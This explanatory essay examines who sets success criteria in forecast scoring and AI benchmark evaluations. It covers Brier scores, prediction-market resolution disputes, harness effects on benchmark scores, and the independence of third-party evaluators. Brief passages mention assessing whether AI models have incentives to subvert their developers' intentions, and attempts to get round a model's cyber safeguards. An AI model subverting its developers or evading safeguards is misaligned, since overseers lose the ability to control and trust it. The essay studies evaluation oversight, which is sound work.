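# Who sets the success criteria in forecast and benchmark evaluations

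## What must be decided before anyone can be scored

An evaluation scores what a person, firm or system has done against a rule for what counts as success. Evaluations can score forecasts, which state how likely a future event is, or use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both require someone to write the success criteria, or the rules for what counts as a correct forecast, a solved task or a passed test. The scored party, meaning the person, firm or system being evaluated, often has some say in those rules. A forecaster may word the question, and an AI company may pay for the test used to evaluate its own model.

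Changing one part of a definition can reverse the verdict on who forecast better. In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their estimates for the contests of 2022 to 2025, which were 8% from Christiano and 16% or more from Yudkowsky. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes OpenAI's announcement in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the rules for human contestants. A public market on the question settled as yes, and Christiano agreed. But the two had taken their definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, which also required developers to open-source the system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had set that condition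 aside in advance as a foolish obstacle. OpenAI had not released its model, so if the condition had been kept, the same performance would have counted as a failure and Christiano would have been the better forecaster.

A benchmark score can depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports results for two setups at maximum reasoning effort. The model scored 62.7% through a plain interface, which left it to keep its own notes, and 98.6% through software that used OpenAI's features for carrying earlier reasoning forward. The second setup reached 99.9% at a lower effort setting. Whether Astra has mastered the test therefore depends on which setup counts as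 a proper way to connect it.

### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast question is a statement about the future, with a deadline and rules for settling it. The resolution is the official ruling on how it turned out, and the resolver is the person or body that makes the ruling. Careful question writers also name a resolution source, which is the publication or record the resolver will rely on. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, often one dollar, if the event happens, so a price of 16 cents on a one-dollar contract implies roughly a 16% chance.

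A prediction market pays according to the ruling on an event, which can differ from what happened. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, an essay from an investment firm, describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, with a federal agency's website as the resolution source. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the agency didn't update the site until November 13, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money.

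A scoring rule is the formula or procedure that turns outcomes or answers into a score. For probability forecasts a common choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the resolver rules that the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

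Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance. If the resolver rules that nine of them happened, each of the nine adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum and the one miss adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score is (0.09 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, which is good. If a stricter reading of the same questions counts only seven as having happened, the score becomes (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. The forecasts and the events haven't changed, but each ruling that moved from yes to no worsened the score by 0.08.

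When two forecasters are compared on a single question, the ruling on how it resolves can determine who forecast better. Christiano gave the olympiad question an 8% chance of resolving to yes, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If it resolves to yes, Yudkowsky has the better Brier score, 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). If it resolves to no, Christiano has the better score, 0.006 against 0.026.

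Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. More precisely, this is the probability that the resolver will rule that the event happened. A forecaster who expects a strict resolver therefore does best to state a lower probability than they give the event itself. In markets, a16z crypto notes a similar effect, where prices start to reflect both the chance of the event and traders' guesses about how the resolver will decide.

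### Benchmarks and their parts

A benchmark combines a set of tasks with a metric. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) adopts a definition that also requires a community of researchers to take up the combination as a shared way of comparing methods. Under this definition, a company's test becomes a benchmark only if other researchers adopt it.

To run a model on the tasks, a tester needs a harness, the software, tools and instructions that connect the two. The plain interface and the OpenAI software in the ARC-AGI-3 case are both harnesses. Because a model may have been trained on the questions, some benchmark builders also keep a hold-out set, test items or solutions that the scored party does not see. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety published 2,700 expert-level questions and kept another set private. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam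 (Preview)*, the private questions are used to measure overfitting, which occurs when a system has learned particular questions rather than the skill behind them. Some evaluations also have a pass mark, the result at which someone declares a system safe, unsafe or in need of safeguards.

A benchmark can be made up of forecast questions. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched one called FutureEval, which gives major AI models a standard prompt and compares their forecasts with those of Metaculus users and selected professionals. At the launch the professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. No model can have trained on FutureEval's answers, since nobody knows them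 yet, but this design does not settle who chooses and words the questions.

### Eight decisions

Whoever sets up an evaluation has to decide what to measure, how to word it, which items to include, how to run the test, how to score it, where to set the pass mark, who rules on disputes and what to publish. They make these decisions in roughly this order, but people often revisit an early choice after seeing results, which is one way evaluations go wrong.

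A benchmark's builders, who may be academics, nonprofit organisations, government institutes or AI companies, usually decide what it measures. In forecasting, a platform, a client or the bettors make that choice. A scored party can push for subjects in which it is strong. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this with a small economic model in which a firm spends effort, at a cost, on raising the weight of test items that favour it, and earns a reward based on its score. The return on that effort grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the design process is to influence. This result is derived from assumed incentives and does not estimate how much steering happens. A question can also be a poor test when nobody has steered the choice. Christiano conceded that the olympiad bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on the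 larger disagreement. He and the other bettor had not managed to find a better question on which they differed.

Platform staff, clients or bettors choose the wording. A party being scored can propose a version that suits it, or simply the one it had in mind. Christiano, commenting on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, hoped the bet would depend on whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold, because this was precise and Yudkowsky had never corrected it. The wording he preferred went against him. Neutral wording is hard even between people acting in good faith. Christiano had also given 4% to an AI solving the "hardest problem", which he defined as usually problem 6, with exceptions based on the subjects of problems 3 and 6. Commenters replied that some problems that are hard for people can be solved by mechanical methods. One of Christiano's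 suggested fixes was to have the hardest problem picked by someone who did not yet know how any machine had done.

A benchmark's builders normally select its items, but a large developer can change the selection by auditing it. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects, published it in August 2024 and used it to track progress. In February 2026, it recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It then audited the successor too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Overly strict tests lower a model's score by rejecting working code, while tests with low coverage raise it by accepting incomplete code. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of the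 tasks, while engineers in its separate human review put the figure at 9.4%. The agent-assisted review thus found fewer than half as many of the faults that raise a model's score. OpenAI published both figures, and there is no sign of intent, but an outside auditor would have had no stake in which faults were found.

Builders can also shape a test by choosing which models to screen its questions on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google set of questions that people find easy, kept a seed question only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of the five were Google's, so the filter does not obviously favour the company. Any such screening still tilts the test towards the weaknesses of the models chosen.

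The evaluator usually decides how to run the test, including the harness, the reasoning effort and the computation budget. The party being scored can supply its own tools or ask for particular settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through OpenAI's software with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result through the plain interface. ARC Prize now reports both conditions, because the plain interface compares models on equal terms and the provider's software measures a model with the features designed for it.

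The builders also decide how to score answers, although a developer can report its results under a different rule. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separate the evaluation criteria, the aspects of an answer that make it good, from the metric, the function that puts a number on them. People who confuse the two can't tell whether the metric fits the criteria. In coding, the criterion might be a usable change to a program and the metric a set of automatic tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR adds that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Scores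 also depend on how repeated tries are counted. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across closely related versions of a question.

In safety testing, the AI company often sets the pass mark for its own models. OpenAI uses evaluation results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Such a company can pick a lenient threshold, or leave it vague and interpret it after seeing the result. Other benchmarks base their mark on human performance, which also takes judgement. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who did not finish makes the mark harder to beat.

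Disputes over forecasts go to the platform's staff or, on some markets, to a vote by people who may have conflicts of interest. Private bettors can name a referee beforehand. In the wager described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to rule if the two sides could not agree. Complaints about a benchmark's answer key normally go to its maintainers. A large developer has the staff to file many complaints and a reason to look hardest at the items its models fail.

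The last decision is what to publish. Evaluators control their own reports unless a contract gives the developer a say, while developers choose what goes into a launch announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* led with the 99.9% and called ARC-AGI-3 saturated. Many reports then compared that figure with an older OpenAI model's 7.8%, although the older model had run on the plain interface. The Next Web acknowledged making the same comparison. A selectively reported figure can reach many more readers than the table it came from. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that journalists perpetuate leaderboards by relying on them.

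### Design authority and infrastructure authority

An evaluator may make most of these decisions and still depend on others to carry them out. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the model access, computing power, data and money the evaluation needs, including the terms on which others may use them.

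In July 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies, held a joint exercise to test AI agents, in which some institutes designed tests that others ran. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored them with their own instruments. The published reports record no case of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues therefore credit Kenya with authority over content, which is only part of design authority, and with no infrastructure authority. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

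The distinction matters for scored parties because an AI company owns the model and so starts with considerable infrastructure authority. ARC Prize designed the ARC-AGI-3 games and the scoring, but the run that produced 99.9% relied on reasoning that OpenAI's system stores and ARC Prize cannot see. Funding gives a company further influence. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists payment by developers among the possible conflicts of interest for evaluators. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI laboratories. It states that the money does not influence its testing, and all donor laboratories have agreed to its standard testing policy.

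## Choosing who writes the criteria

An organiser can let the criteria be written by the scored party, an outside evaluator, a government institute, a standards body or a panel that includes people the system affects. Drafting a forecast question rarely requires secret knowledge, so an outsider can usually do it. AI testing is harder to hand to an outsider, because the company that built a model tends to know more about it than outside testers do.

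### What each candidate offers

The case for letting developers write the criteria rests on expertise, data and security. A Fortune commentary (2026) that argues for outside oversight concedes that most expertise on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models, is inside the companies. They also hold what *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls upstream information, such as training data, design methods and pre-release error records. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, accordingly describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures against them, and third parties confirm or supplement the work.

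Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. That fear is a stronger reason for a company to keep control of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, than to write the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini that kept each side's secrets from the other. Both parties approved the code, and then encrypted questions and weights entered a sealed computing environment at Google. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, alone decrypted and graded its run. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

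An outside evaluator has no model of its own to promote. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued that outsiders bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that "write their own tests and they grade themselves". But outsiders may control only part of an evaluation's design. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers at Google DeepMind chose their own methods, while company staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had previously worked with control both their methods and their criteria.

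The developer may set the agenda even when outside assessors do the evaluation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four assessors of its choosing. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as the claim that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI says the first assessments complement its safety cases, its own arguments that a model is safe enough, so the company's reasoning probably shapes the assessors' questions.

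A government institute answers to the public and can use classified information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that such an institute could also be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch, since it would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

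A standards body can write one set of rules for every company before it knows whose model will pass. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, cites accounting and product safety, where shared standards let investors and shoppers rely on checks they can't do themselves. The institutions behind those standards took decades to build, usually after a crisis. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to first separate the criteria that testers can already measure from those that no method reliably measures. Otherwise, it could lock the whole industry into a poor measure.

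People who live with a system know which of its failures matter to them. Adan and colleagues describe how Kenyan researchers criticized HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. A panel with clinicians from African hospitals could have raised both points before OpenAI finalized the criteria. But such a panel may be unable to check whether a metric works, and whoever appoints its members can influence what they ask for.

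### The Oxford proposal

Different tests may need different authors. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, compares four ways of developing an evaluation. A government institute can do it alone, which protects secrets and independence but costs a lot and does little to build up the field outside the institute. The institute can work jointly with hired experts, which adds their skills but requires coordination. Governments, foundations or AI companies can fund third parties to work on their own, which encourages experiments and replication but weakens quality control. Finally, the AI company can develop the test itself, which is cheap and draws on its expertise but creates a conflict of interest. The four options do not include a standards body or a panel of affected people.

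The memo's abstract promises nine criteria for choosing between these approaches, but its body numbers only eight. Four of them concern the risk:

- how specialised the subject knowledge is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently someone needs the test
- how important it is that the author's incentives favour preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the author needs
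- what development costs
- what technical skill it takes
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works

The worked examples also weigh uncertainty about the risk and the degree of standardisation, which the numbered list leaves out.

An organiser first identifies the actors capable of developing the test, then picks the most suitable of them. The choice depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, it also depends on whether a public body could tell that the test didn't work.

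One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon using public information. The proposed method is an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps people with a related task. In the first step, whoever writes the test needs biological expertise but little technical skill, no classified information and, unless the developer plans to release the weights, no special access to the model. Outside groups, government institutes and companies could all qualify. In the second step, the very large potential harm counts against leaving the work to a company alone. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. If the test covered detailed instructions for advanced weapons and required classified knowledge and deep access to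 the model, they would have government develop it in-house.

The memo sorts tests coarsely. It gives a cyber misuse test the same recommendation as the uplift study, although it rates the cyber work as needing less specialised skill and involving more sensitive information. It also assigns no weights to its criteria, so two organisers could apply them to the same test and choose different authors.

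### Why people may reject a correct result

A result is accurate if it matches how the system really performs, and legitimate if the people affected by it have good reason to accept the process that produced it. A result can have one quality without the other. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity attempt to get round its cyber safeguards. OpenAI may well have been right, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to verify the claim, which left the public with only OpenAI's word.

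A calculation shows why readers discount such results. Suppose a reader thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe, and a fair test would pass 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises the reader's estimate to 90%. If the reader also thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer chose criteria its system would pass whether or not it was safe, the reader should expect 95% of safe systems and 55% of unsafe ones to pass. A pass then raises the estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.55), or about 63%. The reader's estimate is lower even if the developer was honest, because the reader can't tell that from the result.

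Criteria chosen to guarantee a pass never produce a failure, so a failure lowers the estimate to 10% whether or not the reader suspects the developer of choosing such criteria. The unfavorable results a company reports about its own model therefore deserve more trust than the favorable ones.

A ruling's legitimacy also depends on whether the people it binds can see and contest the rules. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes how the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things, and the government showed almost none of its evidence. Even if the order was justified, Anthropic had little reason to accept it as fair, because the government had both set and applied the standard.

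### When only the developer knows enough

An old legal maxim holds that no one should judge their own case. Under it, interested parties can't decide a case, however honest they are, but they can still give evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for independent verification organizations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against stated requirements. Legislators and standards bodies would write the rules without running evaluations, verifiers would apply them, and a separate body, inside or outside government, would approve and oversee the verifiers. Rivals in a bet can agree on the wording without an outside rule-writer because each guards against the other, but a developer testing its own model has no opponent to do this.

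The maxim is harder to follow when nobody outside the company knows enough to write a good test, but the work can still be divided. Thurnherr and colleagues write that developing an evaluation can include working out how harm might occur, turning that into questions a test can answer, finding ways to draw out the model's abilities and deciding how to assess the answers. A developer can contribute to all of this while someone else makes the final decision on the assessment rules and records them before the test. OpenAI already invites a milder form of outside control through methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how it evaluates and interprets risk.

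Outside approval of a test adds little if the approver can't recognise a bad one. Public bodies can build up that expertise over time, but that doesn't help with a model due for release next month. Kalkar and colleagues would let a verifier report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding evidence the verifier needed. However, when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues favour whoever can write one fastest, which will sometimes be the developer. A developer's test is then better than none, provided the report identifies who wrote it.

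### Influence without payment

A developer keeps some influence over the criteria even when someone else writes them, because evaluators and developers often belong to the same small professional community. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Fathom's chief executive estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered those they assess.

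Shared beliefs can shape criteria even without favouritism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says researchers worried about existential risk from AI have built their own intellectual ecosystem. Many prominent ones credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. People who share a view of how AI could go wrong are likely to test for the same dangers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that this closeness could produce an ideological "monoculture". They argue that current plans for outside verification concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more common harms.

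*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, denies that evaluation organisations are independent of AI companies at all. METR's disclosures don't establish this, since they document ties but don't show that anyone softened a criterion because of them. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Someone who fears that AI could end humanity may set a harder test than a neutral drafter would.

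Evaluators can also face pressure because they need access to a company's next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this may lead assessors to avoid findings that could end the relationship. Some evaluators depend on developers less than others. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the nonprofit Redwood Research writes that losing official ties with developers would set Redwood back but not threaten its existence.

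Excluding everyone with past connections would shrink an already small field. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider a blanket ban impractical and undesirable. They add that rotating evaluators reduces continuity, because newcomers have to learn each developer's systems. METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a check from forensic science, in which examiners receive simulated cases among their real ones and don't know which are which. This could reveal whether an evaluator applies the criteria correctly, but not whether the whole field has overlooked a kind of harm. An organiser needs some drafters from outside the field to find that out.

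Government evaluators have political interests. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. This gives CAISI a reason to keep companies cooperative. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises a White House evaluation framework that would keep secret its criteria, its evaluators and the companies it covers. That secrecy would remove much of the public accountability that makes government an attractive choice to write the criteria. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to protect the body that oversees verifiers from political shifts. They also acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect and contain than financial ones.

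### Who held authority in practice

Adan and colleagues examined who holds authority when several organisations share an evaluation. They searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. They also coded each member institute's role in the three joint testing exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes had published, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Ten institutes took part, but the United States missed the last exercise, leaving 29 records.

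When coding design authority, the coders distinguished controlling the framework (such as the definition of harm, the metrics and the scoring tools) from contributing tasks or data. A team held infrastructure authority if no provider could withdraw its resources at will during the funded period. A charitable grant therefore counted as the team's own resource, while a company's computing credits counted as partial control. A team had high independence if it controlled the design, running and publication of its evaluation, and partial independence if it controlled design and publication but relied on resources that someone could withdraw. Three researchers coded every project separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

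| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two |
| Shared | External | 1 | Minimal |
| African-led | External | 3 | Partial |
| African-led | Partial | 1 | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | 2 | High |
| African-led | None used | 2 | Rated for written analysis only |

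No team that controlled only the design rated above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Money wasn't always the obstacle in these cases. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of social media posts for testing how well models recognise sentiment, with their own computers, paid cloud services and no outside funding, and it rated high. The study in which African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the hospitals had no part in its design or analysis.

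The labels can hide the close ties between evaluators and developers that worry critics. Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, is labelled African-led in design, but it tested OpenAI models, among others, with free OpenAI credits, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The labels are also inconsistent about credits. Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits, is labelled as having partial infrastructure authority, while AfroBench, which used Google and OpenAI credits, is labelled as having none.

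In the joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a recorded model run in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't explain which countries ran models. In July 2025, Kenya's institute and three others contributed substantially to the design without leading, and those three others also ran models.

Automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim that this caused the errors. The February exercise gives some reason for caution about that link,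 since disagreement there was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led the work. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. An organiser could give a panel of affected people the same power.

The coding is based on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. An institute may have had a role that these documents don't record, and Canada or Kenya may have chosen not to run models. The twelve projects aren't a representative sample, and two of the joint exercises are also counted among them because Kenya took part, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Records of who held authority also don't show that any of these evaluations would have reached a different result under someone else's criteria.

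## Writing forecast questions that can be settled

A well-written forecast question leaves little to decide after the deadline. Its author states the event, sets the deadline, names a resolution source and a fallback, and lists the edge cases. The author then looks for wording that two honest people could read differently.

A forecast question should ask about an event that a document can prove. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting firm FutureSearch, recommends deciding which event counts and naming the announcement that would prove it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require the title to match the resolution conditions. Otherwise, people who read only the title may forecast a different event.

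A deadline needs a time zone and a rule for which moment counts. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28. Traders had staked more than $115 million on it on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. On March 3 they were still arguing over the timeline, and Polymarket had paid neither side.

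The question writer also has to decide whether the question is about the world or about what a publication will report. Metaculus reviewers have a checklist for this, which has them check whether a question forecasts the named source more than the true answer. If the true answer matters, they check for fallback sources. The checklist also leaves rulings to the platform's administrators or an outside party, so that forecasters don't make them.

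Edge cases are the hardest part, because the question writer has to imagine them in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether the US would invade Venezuela. The contract defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over any part of the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured President Maduro, and the US government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, since the US did not seem to be trying to take territory. The definition depended on the attacker's intention, which outsiders could only infer.

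The last step is the clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test. Wikipedia's *Talk:Clarity test* reproduces a 2001 explanation by Clemen, who credits the idea to Howard. The question writer imagines a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper, instrument reading and technical report. The question passes if the clairvoyant could give the outcome without asking what the writer meant. "Will AI transform the economy by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "transform" means.

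Some questions pass the clairvoyance test but are still impossible to settle because the resolver can't get the evidence. One example is a question about how much computing power a company secretly used to train a model. A question therefore needs both unambiguous wording and evidence that an ordinary person can obtain.

### Rewriting a vague forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its entry for late 2025 forecasts that "models are frequently updated to newer versions", either trained on additional data or partly retrained. In the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, judged that releases had become more frequent. One reader, who took "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, gave the same forecast a B or B-minus.

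The forecast first needs to name a real company, because the scenario follows a fictional one called OpenBrain. It could name OpenAI, replace "frequently" with "at least four new versions", and replace "late 2025" with "July 1 to December 31, 2025". The source could be OpenAI's public release notes, with news agency reports as a fallback. The edge cases include small, cheap models, previews open to only some customers, and unannounced changes.

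The clairvoyant would still have to ask which of OpenAI's many models count. The author can specify the one that ChatGPT uses by default for paying subscribers. The finished question might read:

> Between July 1 and December 31, 2025 (UTC), will OpenAI's release notes announce at least four new versions of the model that ChatGPT uses by default for paying subscribers? Limited previews and unannounced changes do not count. If the notes are unavailable, the resolver will rely on reports from Reuters and the Associated Press.

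A forecaster can now attach a probability and receive a Brier score. But the original forecast was about retraining, and the new one counts announcements. A question about retraining would have been closer to the original but harder to settle, since Lifland and Kokotajlo could say only that several OpenAI models were "probably" continuations of the same base model. The result also depends on the threshold. Four versions in six months is easy to reach and weekly retraining is very hard, so whoever picks the number after seeing the release notes also decides whether the forecast counts as correct.

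### How forecasters keep control of the verdict

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and simple extrapolations of past trends beat them. When he went back to experts after events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, those who had said they were 80% confident were right only about half the time. That record gives a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. In ten-year forecasts, optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time.

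Tetlock also divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, and foxes, who combine several. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary by CXO Advisory, moderate foxes forecast best, but the media prefer the more decisive hedgehogs. The summary also lists three defences experts use after a miss: only the timing was wrong, the event almost happened, or they had bad luck.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American conservatives nor liberals foresaw how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms would be. Conservatives had expected the Soviet system never to change, and liberals feared that President Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Afterwards, nearly everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives, for instance, said they had forced the Soviets to transform.

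These defences are sometimes true. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten, and some events really are close. But forecasters have little reason to mention it when they were right only narrowly. A question writer can make the excuses measurable in advance. Asking for the probability that an event happens by 2027, by 2028 and by 2030 lets the score reflect how early or late a forecast was, and asking for a quantity instead of a yes or no shows how far off it was.

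Vague wording protects forecasters from having to explain a miss, because no outcome clearly proves them wrong. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes Tetlock's later book on the Roman physician Galen, who claimed that his treatment cured everyone except those it did not help, so no patient's death could refute him.

A forecast can also go unscored because its condition is never met. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The condition is reasonable, since the forecasters want governments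 and companies to slow down. But if companies slow down a little and the system does not arrive, someone has to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial". A stricter version would define a substantial slowdown, name who decides whether one occurred, and add an unconditional forecast that can be scored either way.

### How the choice of questions changes a ranking

Two forecasters can swap places even if a resolver rules fairly on every question. Suppose forecaster A has an average Brier score of 0.10 on politics and 0.30 on technology, while forecaster B averages 0.20 on both. If a share *w* of the questions is about politics, A's overall score is

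0.10*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*) = 0.30 − 0.20*w*

Whoever chooses the mix of questions decides whether A or B wins, perhaps without knowing it. B scores 0.20 whatever the mix. A scores 0.16 when 70% of the questions are about politics and 0.24 when 30% are. Lower scores are better, so A wins whenever politics makes up more than half the test.

Forecasters who choose their own questions have a further advantage, because they can pick easy ones. A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) on an event they give probability *p*. This is about 0.05 for events they consider 95% likely and 0.24 for those they consider 60% likely. One forecaster's score can therefore look about five times better than another's only because the questions were easier, so Brier scores from different question sets do not show who forecasts better.

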